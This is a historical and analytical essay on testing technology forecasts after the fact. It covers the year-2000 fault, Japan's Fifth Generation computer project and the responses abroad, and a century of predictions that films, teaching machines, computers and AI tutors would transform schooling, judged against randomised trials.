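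Repairs at banks, insurers and government departments probably averted many real year-2000 computer failures. The fear that hidden chips would fail seems to have been mostly unfounded, because few of those chips used the year at all, even in countries that had not checked them. The forecasts of general collapse were probably wrong too, since even the places that prepared least came nowhere near it.

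### How to tell an averted forecast from a false one

Someone who claims that a predicted harm was averted should be able to show that it was already happening on a small scale before anyone acted. The Michigan tills and the Chrysler test provided that evidence for the date fault. The Army's files on protesters provided it for government surveillance, though not for linked records in particular. George Beard could not have provided it for nervous exhaustion, because nobody could observe the nerve force that his patients had supposedly used up.

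The action must also have been able to prevent that harm. Rewriting a date calculation stops it from going wrong, but cancelling a government data center doesn't change what a credit bureau does. The action must have come early enough, and reached enough of the places at risk, to explain why so little happened.

The best evidence of whether a warning was sound comes from similar places that did not act on it. If they suffered more harm, and the places that did least suffered most, the warning was probably sound. If they fared as well as the places that acted, it was probably exaggerated, unless they benefited from their neighbours' protections, as Italy did. When no such place exists, a researcher can watch what happens after a protection lapses. The federal moves since 2025 may provide such a test, though any abuse could take years to become public.

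People should apply these tests to each prediction separately. Otherwise someone who predicted collapse can take credit for the repair of a payroll program, or a sceptic can count the whole affair as a false alarm and use it to dismiss the next warning. The Sheffield laboratory is better evidence than any spending total, because nobody had corrected its program, which failed just as engineers had said such programs would.

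## Programme evaluations: Japan's Fifth Generation computer project and the reaction abroad

In October 1981 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) invited foreign scientists to Tokyo and told them it planned to develop a computer that could reason from stored knowledge. Many Americans and Europeans took this as a warning that Japan would take over the computer industry, and within three years they had started large programmes of their own. As with the year 2000 fault, the predicted harm did not come. Much of the evidence about what happened comes from programme evaluations, in which experts judge whether a project met its goals, but the experts disagreed about what this project's goals had been.

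### A computer that runs on rules

Engineers counted computer generations by their parts, from vacuum tubes to transistors to increasingly dense chips. MITI's planners wanted a fifth generation that would also work differently. *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (Kahaner, 1993), by an American scientist who reported on Japanese computing for the US Navy, reproduces the official history by Koichi Furukawa, a deputy director of the project. According to Furukawa, the planning committees met more than a hundred times between 1979 and 1981 and chose machines that would use many processors at once to run logic programs.

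In most programming languages, a programmer writes the steps that the computer should follow. In logic programming, she writes facts and rules, and the computer finds the steps. For example, here are two lines of Prolog, the best-known logic language:

```
parent(mary, john).
child(X, Y) :- parent(Y, X).
```

The first line is a fact, that Mary is John's parent. The second is a rule, that X is a child of Y if Y is a parent of X. If someone asks whose child John is, the computer applies the rule, finds the fact and returns "mary", although the program never lists John as anyone's child. This step is one logical inference. A programmer could, in principle, write a doctor's knowledge as thousands of such rules. Several processors could try different rules at the same time, which is why the planners thought logic would suit parallel machines.

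The planners wanted a prototype with 1,000 processors that would make between 100 million and 1 billion logical inferences a second. The project's first workstation made about 35,000 a second, according to *Japan Computer Quarterly* (1993), published by JIPDEC, the centre that had organised the planning. In 1982 MITI set up an institute called ICOT to do the work over ten years, later extended to eleven. Its research director, Kazuhiro Fuchi, borrowed about 40 researchers, all under 35, from computer companies for three years at a time.

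### The stated goals and the imagined ones

According to Furukawa, earlier national projects had helped Japanese industry catch up, while this one was supposed to contribute original research to the world. Fuchi told the American magazine Creative Computing (1984) that short-term benefits did not require a national project, because companies could achieve them alone.

However, the planners had encouraged bigger hopes. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, admits that the first official report included a vision of knowledge engineering "for political reasons", and that the public mistook this vision for the project's final targets. Fuchi said in 1992 that the planners had dropped machine translation before work began, because nobody could complete a highly intelligent system in ten years. In 1989 the Los Angeles Times article *‘Fifth-Generation Computer’ Makes U.S. Debut*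 reported that Japan had announced a multibillion-dollar effort to build a machine that could think, talk and respond to voice commands. It treated the project's work on parallel processing and logic programming as a change of direction, although both had been in the plan from the start.

### A call to arms and a sceptical reply

Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist, helped pioneer expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. In 1983 he and the science writer Pamela McCorduck published *The Fifth Generation*. They expected knowledge engineering, the building of expert systems, to dominate computing by the 1990s. They also thought the United States would be in deep trouble unless it organised an effort to match Japan's.

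*Broken Promises & Empty Threats* (Garvey, 2018) summarises their argument that knowledge was becoming more valuable than raw materials, and that Japan, which had few raw materials, would have to lead the knowledge industry. They argued that Japan would then become the dominant industrial power and leave America as "the first great postindustrial agrarian society". Birss's newspaper review, *Computers that think in Japanese?*, reports that the British computer maker Clive Sinclair called the book essential reading.

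Feigenbaum stood to gain professionally from the alarm. Garvey reports that Feigenbaum praised the project in a keynote speech at the Tokyo conference, then toured American universities at his own expense to warn about it. The Pentagon had cut its funding for artificial intelligence in the 1970s, and a foreign rival was a good argument for restoring it. Feigenbaum's stake is a reason to check his forecast against the views of people with less to gain, though it does not show that he was insincere.

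John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, could have benefited from the panic over the project, which makes his assessment a useful check on it. In his *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* (1983), he expected ICOT to succeed in building parallel machines for logic programs, which he considered straightforward engineering. He doubted that it could give computers common sense in ten years, because that required discoveries "that cannot be scheduled in advance". When he visited ICOT, he asked who was working on common sense and was told "no-one".

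McCarthy also opposed a single American programme modelled on the Moon landings. The Apollo engineers could plan every stage and cut whatever did not fit, but nobody yet knew which research would lead to intelligent machines. He wanted the government to fund the best ideas that researchers proposed themselves.

Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT, who wrote the ELIZA program, was harsher. *The Computer in Your Future* (1983), his review of the same book, compared Japan's ambitions with what Simon and Newell had claimed for their programs in 1958, according to Garvey.

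### Four programmes abroad

| Programme | Start | Budget | Sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCC | Founded 1982 | Tens of millions of dollars a year | American companies |
| Strategic Computing | 1983 | About $1 billion over ten years | US Defense Department |
| Alvey | 1983 | £350 million over five years | British government and industry |
| ESPRIT | Pilot 1983, main phase 1984 | About $1.5 billion over five years | European Community and industry |

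The Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), in Austin, Texas, was a research company jointly owned by competing American firms. It had 13 members by Garvey's count. William Norris, the head of Control Data, called the firms together in early 1982, a few months after the Tokyo conference. MCC was therefore a fairly direct response to Japan, but not to Feigenbaum and McCorduck's book, which came out a year later.

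Under Strategic Computing, the Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, planned a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help naval commanders. A 1992 *New York Times* article, which Watkins reproduces in *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, described the programme as only partly a response to Japan, and its military projects support that.

In Britain, a committee under John Alvey of British Telecom proposed a joint programme for government, companies and universities. Hansard (1983), the record of Parliament, shows that ministers had appointed the committee at the industry's request, amid concern about "the increasing threat of overseas competition". In January 1984, a speaker in the House of Lords credited the Japanese project with opening "a new epoch" in information technology (Hansard, 1984).

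Philip Treleaven, a British computer scientist, thought Europe's response began at the Tokyo conference. In *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, he recalls that the government delegations went home believing that Japan organised industrial research better and might come to lead the world in computers. He credits that belief with both Alvey and ESPRIT, the European Community's programme. Garvey thinks Strategic Computing's budget inspired ESPRIT, but the timing makes this unlikely. The European commissioner Étienne Davignon was already bringing the big electronics firms together before the Tokyo conference, and ESPRIT's pilot projects began in the year DARPA published its plan. Japan's project probably helped Davignon win support for an idea he already had.

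### What the money bought

The project cost 54.15 billion yen, or $416.54 million, according to the abstract of Ishikawa (1993), *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*. The dollar figure depends heavily on the exchange rate. JIPDEC converted each year's budget at roughly the rate of the time, and its figures total about $327 million. By either figure, Japan spent less than half of what DARPA spent in response.

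ICOT built several hundred logic workstations and five models of parallel machine, the largest with 512 processors. Bibel reports that this machine reached 100 million inferences a second, the bottom of the target range. ICOT also wrote a complete operating system in its own logic language, KL1, along with experimental programs for designing chips, comparing proteins and reasoning about legal cases. Some of these programs ran almost twice as fast on twice as many processors. MITI gave the software away in 1992.

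Press coverage of the project was mixed in 1989 and negative by 1992. In October 1989 ICOT showed American scientists a 16-processor machine at Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, and said its 64-processor machine was too heavy to bring. Chris Mead, who edited a newsletter on Japanese technology, told the Los Angeles Times that 64 was "quite a step down" from 1,000, and argued that markets usually find what works faster than governments do. His comparison was premature, since the full 1,000-processor prototype was not due until the project's final stage. Ewing Lusk, one of the hosts at Argonne, thought the project was more or less on track. By June 1992 the *New York Times* had concluded that the project was ending without meeting many of its goals or producing technology that Japanese companies wanted.

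The official accounts were more favourable. Fuchi said that month that the project had achieved at least as much as he had hoped. The editor of JIPDEC's journal was more guarded, writing that it had met its objectives "to a certain extent".

### The invited judges

ICOT also invited foreign experts to an evaluation workshop in June 1992. Shapiro (1992), an Israeli computer scientist who took part, compared the workshop to "psychological warfare" against the two MITI officials present. One member after another of what he called the "Logic Programming Mafia" stood up to praise the project and ask MITI to extend it. Shapiro joined in, and suggested that ICOT offer about fifty foreign research groups grants of 10 million yen a year each.

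Several of the judges had close ties to the work, and those best able to judge the science belonged to a field that stood to gain from a good verdict. ICOT had developed KL1 from ideas in earlier languages by Shapiro and by Keith Clark of Imperial College London, who also wrote an evaluation. In *ICOT Evaluation Report*, Tick (1992) mentions that he had spent a year at ICOT on an American government grant. Bibel had known Fuchi since 1979 and shared his faith in logic, and he conceded that readers might consider him biased. Alain Michard was more of an outsider. He explained in his *Report for the Evaluation of the FGCS Project* (1992) that the project's subjects were not his own, so he would concentrate on how people could use the results.

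For that reason, their criticisms are more convincing than their praise. Shapiro thought ICOT had reached its technical goals but had not shown that logic programming was better than the alternatives, partly because its researchers had invented applications instead of working with people who needed them. In *FGCS Project Evaluation Report* (1992), Clark expected the software to be the lasting legacy and asked whether ICOT had needed to build five machines.

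Bibel described four ways to judge such a project. An accountant would compare the results with the original plan, and Bibel thought the central targets had been met. A journalist would compare them with public expectations, which had been far too high. An economist would look for economic effects and find almost none, so the project would count as "a total failure", at least for now. Bibel preferred to compare what had happened with what would have happened without the project, and by that standard he called it an outstanding success.

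His fourth standard is the right one, but an evaluator cannot observe what would have happened without the programme. Tick's main example of success was that ICOT had taught young engineers from rival companies to work with one another, with universities and with foreigners. But he thought the companies could probably have gained their experience of chip design from a more conventional project. Evaluators can usually establish what a programme built and whether it worked, but to learn what ICOT changed, they would need to compare its engineers with a similar group who never went there.

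### Why the machines had no successors

ICOT's specialised hardware had to compete with ordinary processors that got faster every year. Suppose a special machine runs logic programs ten times as fast as an ordinary one but takes five years to design and build. If ordinary processors double in speed every eighteen months, they will roughly match the special machine by the time it is finished, and they will be cheaper because manufacturers sell them by the million. Bibel admitted that this might be happening, although he expected special machines to win eventually.

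Parallel machines also required a different kind of logic language. Suppose Mary has two children and a Prolog program is searching for one who is a pilot. If it tries her son John first and he is not a pilot, it goes back and tries the other child. This backtracking is hard to coordinate across many processors. ICOT therefore based KL1 on a language in which the program commits to one choice and cannot return to the others. KL1 ran well in parallel, but programmers had to write much of the search themselves, which removed part of the appeal of logic programming.

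Few outsiders could try the project's results. Kahaner's summary explains that large KL1 programs needed ICOT's own machines, and that the version for ordinary Unix computers was good enough only for learning the language. Another evaluator, in *Some Reflections on the Fifth Generation Project*, thought this had deprived ICOT of useful criticism from other researchers. ICOT began adapting the software for ordinary computers as the project ended, by which time most potential users had already chosen other tools.

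Even a fast inference machine needs facts and rules to work from. Engineers had to interview specialists and turn what they said into rules, then revise the rules whenever a new case contradicted them. Specialists often could not explain how they reached their decisions. Everyday knowledge was even harder to capture, as Bar-Hillel's example of the toy box in the pen had shown in 1960. The most determined attempt to write it down was Cyc, which Douglas Lenat started at MCC in 1984. His staff entered millions of statements over several decades, but Cyc never acquired the general common sense he had hoped for.

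### Garvey's defence

Garvey argues that Americans condemned the project for failing at something it had never attempted. It was a public research project with no plans for commercial products, but Feigenbaum and others had presented it as an economic attack. In a later article, *Artificial Intelligence and Japan's Fifth Generation* (2019), Garvey describes it as the first large national AI project free of military influence and corporate profit motives. Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, also argue that making Japanese industry more competitive "was never the goal".

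This is a good answer to anyone who calls the project a failed attempt to conquer the computer market, but it is less convincing about the technology. When Shapiro reread the report he had written on ICOT in 1982, he found that he had described ICOT's ultimate goal as systems suitable for the main computer applications of the next decade. ICOT did not achieve that practical aim. Its leaders had also benefited from the grand vision in the first report, so they bear some responsibility for the disappointment.

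Garvey also complains that nobody held the foreign programmes to the same standard. He quotes a participant at a Strategic Computing conference who considered the programme a success already because "We've got the money." But some people did look critically at these programmes. Brian Oakley, who had directed Alvey, conceded an "apparently less than optimal impact" in the abstract of his paper *Look Back in Alvey*, and argued that paying for research was not enough to create a high-technology industry. A London School of Economics thesis, *Policy-making in information technology*, questions whether the government should have let an industry dominated by defence contractors shape the policy.

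Alvey got companies and universities to work together, which Stansell, in *Alvey Provides Model for Collaboration*, considered its main legacy, but it did not secure the British computer industry. In 1990 the Japanese company Fujitsu bought control of ICL, Britain's largest computer maker.

ESPRIT had similar results. Treleaven wrote that his university in London now worked more closely with Philips, Siemens and Thomson than with any British firm. But the European Commission's *ESPRIT 1991/92* still described "a critical time" for the industry after eight years of support. Strategic Computing produced a vehicle that could follow a road slowly in tests, but DARPA abandoned it before it was of any use to soldiers. MCC licensed some software and closed in 2000 without changing the industry much.

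### Two forecasts

The forecast that Japan would dominate computing through the Fifth Generation project was false. The foreign programmes were not the reason it failed, because they did not produce the Intel chips and Microsoft software that dominated personal computers in the 1990s. Japanese companies had the first chance to use ICOT's results and found little to sell. Americans had better reason to worry about Japan's memory chips, which were taking over the world market in the 1980s. McCarthy pointed out in a draft of his review that ICOT was a small part of Japanese computer research and that the rest was very competitive.

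Knowledge engineering did not dominate computing in any country by the 1990s, so the forecast about the technology would have failed even if Japan had never been involved. Fuchi's own prediction came closer. He said in 1992 that parallel inference would need about five more years to mature, and that researchers who started from other ideas would end up with much the same concept. He was right about the hardware, though parallel machines took about twenty years, not five, to become essential to artificial intelligence. But the programs that run on them learn from examples by multiplying huge tables of numbers rather than by logical inference, so his forecast about logic was misdirected at best.

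## Classroom trials: repeated predictions that computers would revolutionise schooling

The experts who evaluated Japan's Fifth Generation project could not observe what would have happened without it. Education researchers can estimate this for a teaching program by running a randomised trial, as they have done for decades. Predictions that machines would transform schools are much older than these trials and began with the film projector.

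### Edison's deadlines

In July 1913 Thomas Edison told a theatre newspaper that books would soon be obsolete in public schools and that the school system would be "completely changed inside of ten years". Muninn's *Thomas Edison's Education Predictions* (2025) traces this and similar remarks to the original magazines. Edison had been promoting films for teaching since 1911, while he also had a home projector to sell. He planned to make films on about 4,000 subjects and rent them to schools for eight dollars a week.

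Thomas Edison's best-known prediction about schooling dates from 1922, when he said that films would largely replace textbooks "in a few years". He put the efficiency of schoolbooks at about 2 percent and thought films could reach 100 percent, but did not explain how he had measured either. In 1925 he conceded that films had so far been used mainly for entertainment and that educators had failed to respond, but he predicted that within another ten years textbooks, as the main means of teaching, would be as obsolete as the horse and carriage.

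A 1936 survey is well timed to check that last deadline. Two historians reported in Education Week in 1985 that it found about 6,000 silent-film projectors and 450 sound projectors in 21,000 American school districts, or less than one projector for every three districts. Teachers did come to show films, and later videos, but mostly alongside textbooks, so Edison's forecast that films would replace textbooks was false.

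### A tutor for each pupil

In the 1920s the psychologist Sidney Pressey built a machine that, unlike a film, let each pupil work alone and at their own pace. Pupils pressed a key to answer a multiple-choice question and moved on only when the answer was right. Pressey expected an "industrial revolution" in education, and gave up in 1932 when it had not come.

The Harvard psychologist B. F. Skinner took up the idea in the 1950s. *Teaching Machines* (Skinner, 1958) described lessons made of very small steps, so that the pupil would nearly always be right. For example, a child learning to spell "manufacture" copies the word, picks out the part it shares with "factory", fills in missing letters, and then writes the whole word from memory. The machine confirms each answer at once. Skinner compared its effect to a private tutor's, but denied that machines would replace teachers, and said that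 nobody had yet attempted a large evaluation. He had tried the machines on nearly 200 Harvard and Radcliffe students, who said they learned more in less time, but he did not test them on the material. In the 1980s he recalled that he was soon telling people students could learn twice as much in the same time.

In 1966 the Stanford philosopher Patrick Suppes predicted in *The Uses of Computers in Education* that "in a few more years" millions of schoolchildren would have the services of a tutor "as well-informed and responsive as Aristotle". Later writers sometimes misreport this as a promise to every child.

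The system Suppes had built was much simpler. Pupils near Stanford spent five to ten minutes a day at a teletype machine, answering about 20 arithmetic questions. Those who got more than 80 percent right moved up one of five levels the next day, and those who got less than 60 percent right moved down. In one six-day exercise, the share of correct answers rose from 53 percent to over 90 percent. But the pupils were given the same 48 types of problem every two days, and Suppes gave no figures for children who had practised on paper.

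Suppes acknowledged that this was far from a tutor like Aristotle. A tutor has to understand what a pupil is asking, and a young child has to be able to ask aloud, and he called both problems unsolved. Programs that could hold such a conversation on almost any school subject reached the public in the 2020s, so his forecast is best described as coming true about half a century late. These programs still make mistakes, and whether they are as good as Aristotle depends on how many mistakes are acceptable in a tutor.

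Seymour Papert, the MIT mathematician who had planned the summer vision project of 1966, wanted children to learn by programming computers, not by taking lessons from them. In 1984 he predicted that "the computer will blow up the school", by which he meant classes, age groups, examinations and a fixed curriculum. People often leave out his condition that this would happen only where children had access to computers "on a sufficient scale" (The Daily Papert, 2011). He gave no date, and a defender can always say that the scale is not yet sufficient. But many districts in rich countries have since given every pupil a laptop or tablet, and their schools still have classes, age groups and examinations.

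### Half of all courses by 2019

In 2008 the Harvard business professor Clayton Christensen and his co-authors made a more testable forecast, that half of all American high school courses would be online by 2019. They were extrapolating from past growth. THE Journal's *Half of High School Classes Could Be Online by 2019* (2008) puts the online share at about 1 percent of courses in 2007, 22 times the share in 2000.

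The curve was S-shaped, meaning that the ratio of new to old grows by a constant factor each year. In 2007 there was 1 online course for every 99 ordinary ones, and since 2000 that ratio had been doubling about every nineteen months. At that rate, an even split would take between six and seven more doublings, or a little over ten years, and would arrive in about 2018. Christensen told Education Week (2008) that the year might be 2017, 2019 or 2020, and that the forecast assumed no change in the projected supply of teachers or in the relative costs of the two kinds of teaching.

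The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that the other 99 percent of courses would move online as readily as the first 1 percent. Many early online pupils wanted a course their school didn't offer, such as advanced physics in a small rural school, or had failed a course and needed to repeat it. A school with a physics teacher and a full classroom had much less reason to switch.

Five years later the authors kept their date but were less strict about which courses counted as online. Education Next's *Data Support Disruption Theory As Online, Blended Learning Grow* describes the forecast as covering courses delivered online "in some form or fashion", which could include a class in an ordinary school where pupils do some of their work on a website. LA School Report points out that nobody collected the figures needed to check this version, though educational software had spread widely. The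 forecast failed on its plain reading, as DigiLearn's *Disrupting Class got the numbers wrong but the theory right* concedes while defending the reasoning behind it.

### The year of the MOOC

The predictions extended to universities in 2012, when several companies began to offer massive open online courses (MOOCs), which anyone could take free. Sebastian Thrun, a Stanford computer scientist who had founded one of these companies, Udacity, made the most quoted claim. According to *Wired*'s paraphrase, reproduced in Hack Education's *Minding the Future* (2013), he said that in ten years job applicants would be boasting of Udacity degrees, and that in fifty years only ten institutions in the world would deliver higher education. In 2013 Thrun told *Fast Company* that "we have a lousy product". The ten-year deadline has now passed, and few employers have seen a Udacity degree. The fifty-year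 deadline is 2062.

*The MOOC Pivot* (Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente, 2019) examined 565 runs of 261 courses between October 2012 and May 2018 on edX, the platform that Harvard and MIT set up (Times Higher Education, *Online university courses for the masses fail to materialise*). Most learners never returned after their first year. In 2017–18 only about 3 percent of all participants finished a course, compared with 46 percent of those who had paid for a certificate. More than 80 percent of enrolments came from countries that the United Nations rates high or very high in human development, although supporters had hoped to reach people with no university nearby (Harvard Magazine, *Will future online education become limited to professional degrees?*, 2019).

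Free courses attract people who only want to watch one lecture, so a low completion rate alone does not show that a course failed. The geographic distribution of students is harder to excuse. MOOC companies also found paying customers for online master's degrees, which established universities award. The courses therefore changed higher education somewhat, by giving these universities a new way to sell degrees.

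### Cuban's explanation, and his own failed forecast

Larry Cuban, a historian of education and former teacher and school superintendent, offered the best-known explanation of why schools outlast such predictions. In *Teachers and Machines* (1986), he identified the same cycle with film, radio, television and the desktop computer: promoters made large claims, researchers then found that teachers made little use of the machine, and the promoters blamed the teachers.

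Cuban thought the teachers usually had good reasons. One person has to keep perhaps thirty children occupied and in order while they learn. A textbook or a blackboard helps with that because it is cheap, needs no booking and rarely breaks, whereas a projector has to be fetched, threaded and returned on time. Schools also group children by age and expect each group to cover a year's work in a year, so a machine that lets one child get ahead creates a problem for next year's teacher. Secondary schools have a timetable of separate subjects and examinations at the end, which leaves even less room for experiment. People outside the classroom had also chosen the machines, and Cuban remarked that nobody would think it proper for a hospital administrator to order surgeons to use a new tool.

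The idea that teachers adopt whatever helps them do what they already do mostly fits the record. Cheap paper, paperback books and pocket calculators all entered classrooms, and in the mid-1980s elementary schools spent about 40 percent of their computer time on drill.

The American Prospect objected in 1996 that Cuban's pattern might not hold for computers. Administrators had imposed film and television, but teachers and pupils were asking for computers, and a personal computer could serve many purposes. The proportion of American schools with computers had risen from 18 percent in 1981 to 98 percent in 1991, but pupils still used them for only a little over an hour a week, about 4 percent of teaching time.

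The objection turned out to be half right. In 1986 Cuban had predicted that computers would seldom take up more than 10 percent of teaching time in elementary schools, and no more than 5 percent in secondary schools. In an interview published as *The dubious promise of educational technologies* (Cuban and Jandrić, 2015), he admitted that this forecast had "flat-lined". He guessed that over 30 percent of teachers used digital devices in lessons at least weekly, and another 30 to 40 percent at least monthly. Those are shares of teachers rather than of time, so they don't strictly test his prediction, but he didn't use this to defend his forecast. He claimed success only for his forecast that enthusiasts would find teachers' use of computers unimaginative.

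His account therefore explains how schools absorb a machine better than it predicts how much they will use it. He has since forecast that well over 90 percent of American schools will still be physical and age-graded around 2040.

### What an effect size measures

None of this shows whether children learn more from the machines. Trials report the answer as an *effect size*, which makes results on different tests comparable:

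effect size = (average score with the program − average score without it) ÷ standard deviation of scores

The standard deviation measures how widely pupils' scores spread around the average. If the average on a test is 60 and the standard deviation is 15, a program that raises the average to 63 has an effect size of 0.2. It would move a pupil from the middle of the class to ahead of about 58% of the class. Most things schools try have a smaller effect. The economist Matthew Kraft collected 747 randomised trials in *Interpreting Effect Sizes of Education Interventions* (2020) and found a median effect of 0.10. He suggested calling anything above 0.20 large.

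Effect sizes still need to be interpreted carefully. A test written to match a program's lessons usually produces a larger effect than a general examination, as does a test taken the same afternoon rather than later.

### PLATO, TICCIT and the federal study

In the 1970s the National Science Foundation paid the Educational Testing Service to evaluate two computer systems in American community colleges. PLATO, from the University of Illinois, supplemented ordinary classes with computer lessons. TICCIT, from the MITRE Corporation and Brigham Young University, taught most of a course by itself. Alderman, Appel and Murphy summarised the results in *PLATO and TICCIT* (1978). PLATO had no consistent effect on achievement, though students and teachers liked it. Students who finished the TICCIT mathematics course scored about 10 percent higher than those who finished the ordinary course. However,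 only 16 percent of TICCIT mathematics students finished within the term, compared with 50 percent in ordinary classes.

The difference in completion rates makes the averages hard to compare. If 100 students start each course, TICCIT's average comes from 16 people and the lecturer's from 50. Those 16 were probably the most determined students, who would have done well in either course. The evaluators adjusted for earlier test scores but could not adjust fully for determination. MOOCs also had low completion rates forty years later.

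Suppes's drill did better when researchers tested it properly. A randomised study in Los Angeles elementary schools found that lessons from the company he had founded produced clear gains in arithmetic and smaller ones in reading. A few minutes of daily practice by computer could therefore teach arithmetic, roughly as his own early results had suggested.

The largest early test of commercial software was *Effectiveness of Reading and Mathematics Software Products* (2007), in which Mark Dynarski and colleagues studied 16 products for the US Department of Education. The products were chosen from 160 submissions, partly because earlier evidence favoured them. The researchers randomly assigned 439 teachers in 132 schools to use a product or teach as usual, and tested more than 9,000 pupils at the end of the year. Average effect sizes ranged from −0.06 in algebra to 0.07 in sixth-grade mathematics,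 and none was distinguishable from zero.

Defenders of software replied that teachers needed more than a year to learn to use it. Results changed little in a second year with ten of the products, but another trial gave the defenders some support. In *Effectiveness of Cognitive Tutor Algebra I at Scale* (2014), John Pane and colleagues randomly assigned 147 schools to use or not use an algebra course that combined software with new textbooks and lesson plans. The course produced no gain in the first year, but in the second it raised high school students' scores by about 0.20 standard deviations. This delay would make sense if teachers, like factory managers, had to reorganise their work before they could benefit from a new machine.

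### Laptops in Peru, lessons in Delhi

One Laptop per Child, which Papert's MIT colleague Nicholas Negroponte launched in 2005, tested Papert's hopes most directly. It designed a cheap, tough laptop that children would use to explore and teach themselves. Peru bought more than 900,000. In *Technology and Child Development* (2017), Julian Cristia and colleagues reported on a trial in about 320 rural primary schools there. The schools that received laptops went from one computer for every eight pupils to more than one each. After about fifteen months, their pupils did no better in mathematics or language.

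Santiago Cueto and colleagues followed the programme for ten years in *Laptops in the Long Run* (2025), using official records from 531 schools. Pupils in the schools with laptops were no more likely to finish secondary school or enter university. They were better at using computers, but not at school subjects. Most of the schools had no internet connection, and teachers had only brief training and seldom used the laptops in class. The trial is therefore strong evidence against the idea that children need only a laptop, but it shows little about what a well-supported programme might do.

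Mindspark, an Indian computer program, tests each child and sets lessons at the level she has actually reached. This matters in Delhi, where the average sixth-grade pupil in one study was about two and a half years behind in mathematics and could follow little of what the teacher said. Karthik Muralidharan, Abhijeet Singh and Alejandro Ganimian tested the program in *Disrupting Education?* (2019) by holding a lottery among 619 pupils for free places at after-school centres. Each session consisted of 45 minutes on the software and 45 minutes in a small group with an assistant. After four and a half months, the lottery winners were ahead of the losers by 0.37 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.23 in Hindi, although on average they had attended only 58 percent of the sessions.

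Some of these large gains may have come from the extra teaching time and the assistants. The researchers answered that after-school tutoring without the software had brought no improvement in another Delhi trial. The winners did not improve on their schools' own mathematics examinations, which supports the researchers but also shows the limit of the method. A seventh-grade pupil who has just mastered fourth-grade fractions has learned a great deal but will still fail a seventh-grade paper. Muralidharan and Singh later tested a version during the school day in government schools in Rajasthan and found gains of about 0.2 in both subjects after eighteen months.

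### Tutors that can talk

Suppes was stopped because pupils could not ask his computers questions in their own words. Pupils can now do this with language models, but they can also use them to do their homework, which is a new obstacle.

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025), by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, reports a trial in which nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school practised mathematics in four sessions. Some classes used only their books and notes, some had a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4, and some had a version that gave hints instead of answers, with guidance the teachers had written. During practice, pupils with the plain chatbot scored 48 percent higher than those with only books and notes, and pupils with the hinting version scored 127 percent higher. All the pupils then sat an examination without help. Compared with pupils who had used only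 books and notes, those who had used the plain chatbot scored 17 percent lower, and those who had used the hinting version scored about the same.

The plain chatbot had evidently been doing the pupils' work. The version that gave hints more than doubled practice scores but produced no measurable learning. Any company that judges its tutor by how well pupils do while using it could mistake higher scores for learning.

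AI assistance can also hinder learning in adults. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50 percent on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 percent for those without one. Programmers who asked the assistant for explanations did better than those who let it write the code, though they may have been keener to learn in the first place.

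Other trials have found gains. In *AI Tutoring Outperforms In-Class Active Learning* (2025), Gregory Kestin and colleagues taught 194 Harvard physics students two lessons, one in class and one at home with an AI tutor. Half the students used the tutor for the first lesson and half for the second. They learned about twice as much with the tutor, an effect size of at least 0.7, usually in less time. The staff had written the tutor's instructions and step-by-step solutions for both lessons. But the tests came straight after the lessons, and Harvard students are good at working alone.

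A World Bank team tested a much less select group in *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (2025). Secondary pupils in Benin City, Nigeria, practised English with Microsoft's Copilot in teacher-guided after-school sessions for six weeks. They finished about 0.23 standard deviations ahead of the comparison group in English. That group had no extra lessons, so the trial shows that the programme as a whole worked, but not how much of the gain was due to the chatbot.

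A trial in Taiwan better separates the effect of personalising the problems from the effect of having an AI tutor. In *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Angel Chung and colleagues gave nearly 800 high school students the same AI tutor for a five-month programming course. Half worked through the problems in a fixed order, and the software chose each problem for the rest based on how they were doing. The second group scored about 0.15 standard deviations higher on a final exam taken without AI. This effect is smaller than the one in the Harvard trial, but it was measured over a whole course instead of two lessons, and the comparison group also had a tutor.

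### A program and a school

In the programs that taught well, pupils worked for a set time each day or week, on a subject that breaks into steps, at a level close to what they already knew, and usually with an adult in the room. Suppes's arithmetic drill in the 1960s and Mindspark in Delhi met these conditions, while the laptops in Peru met hardly any of them.

These trials do not show that such programs could replace a school. Every student in them was also enrolled at an ordinary school or university, which decided what to teach, got students to turn up and gave them a reason to care about the result. Schools also look after children while their parents work, teach them to get along with people they did not choose, and award certificates that employers trust. Cuban makes this point against people who have predicted the end of schools, and mathematics test scores do not measure these functions.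 The schools in the trials also kept their teachers, so the results cannot show what would happen if every school adopted such a program and hired fewer teachers.

The closest thing to a test of the larger forecast came in the spring of 2020, a year after Christensen's deadline, when the pandemic closed nearly all American schools and moved their classes online. *The Consequences of Remote and Hybrid Instruction During the Pandemic* (2022), by Dan Goldhaber and colleagues, compared the test scores of 2.1 million pupils. Pupils fell further behind where schools stayed remote for longer, and the losses were worst in poor districts. This was a harsh trial of online schooling, because teachers had had no time to prepare and families were coping with illness and lost jobs. But parents, teachers and pupils had by then all used the technology daily for months, and most of them went back to the classroom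 when they were free to choose.

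## Scored collections of forecasts: how often long-range predictions were right

Clayton Christensen's forecast about online courses was easy to check because it gave a number and a date, but one miss is poor evidence of how often such forecasts fail. Some researchers have therefore scored whole lists of old forecasts, including unremarkable ones that came true.

Denrell and Fang (2010) used a mathematical model to show that someone who correctly predicts an extreme event, such as a surprise hit product, may be a worse forecaster than people who missed it. Careful forecasters seldom predict extreme events, so the people who get one right are often those who predict them all the time. Two laboratory experiments and the *Wall Street Journal*'s survey of economists fitted the model. An economist who predicts a crash every year will eventually be right, so judging his skill requires the full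 list of his forecasts.

### A hundred forecasts for the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist and co-founder of the Hudson Institute, and his colleague Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they called "very likely in the last third of the twentieth century". Albright (2002) asked eight experts to score the list for *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*

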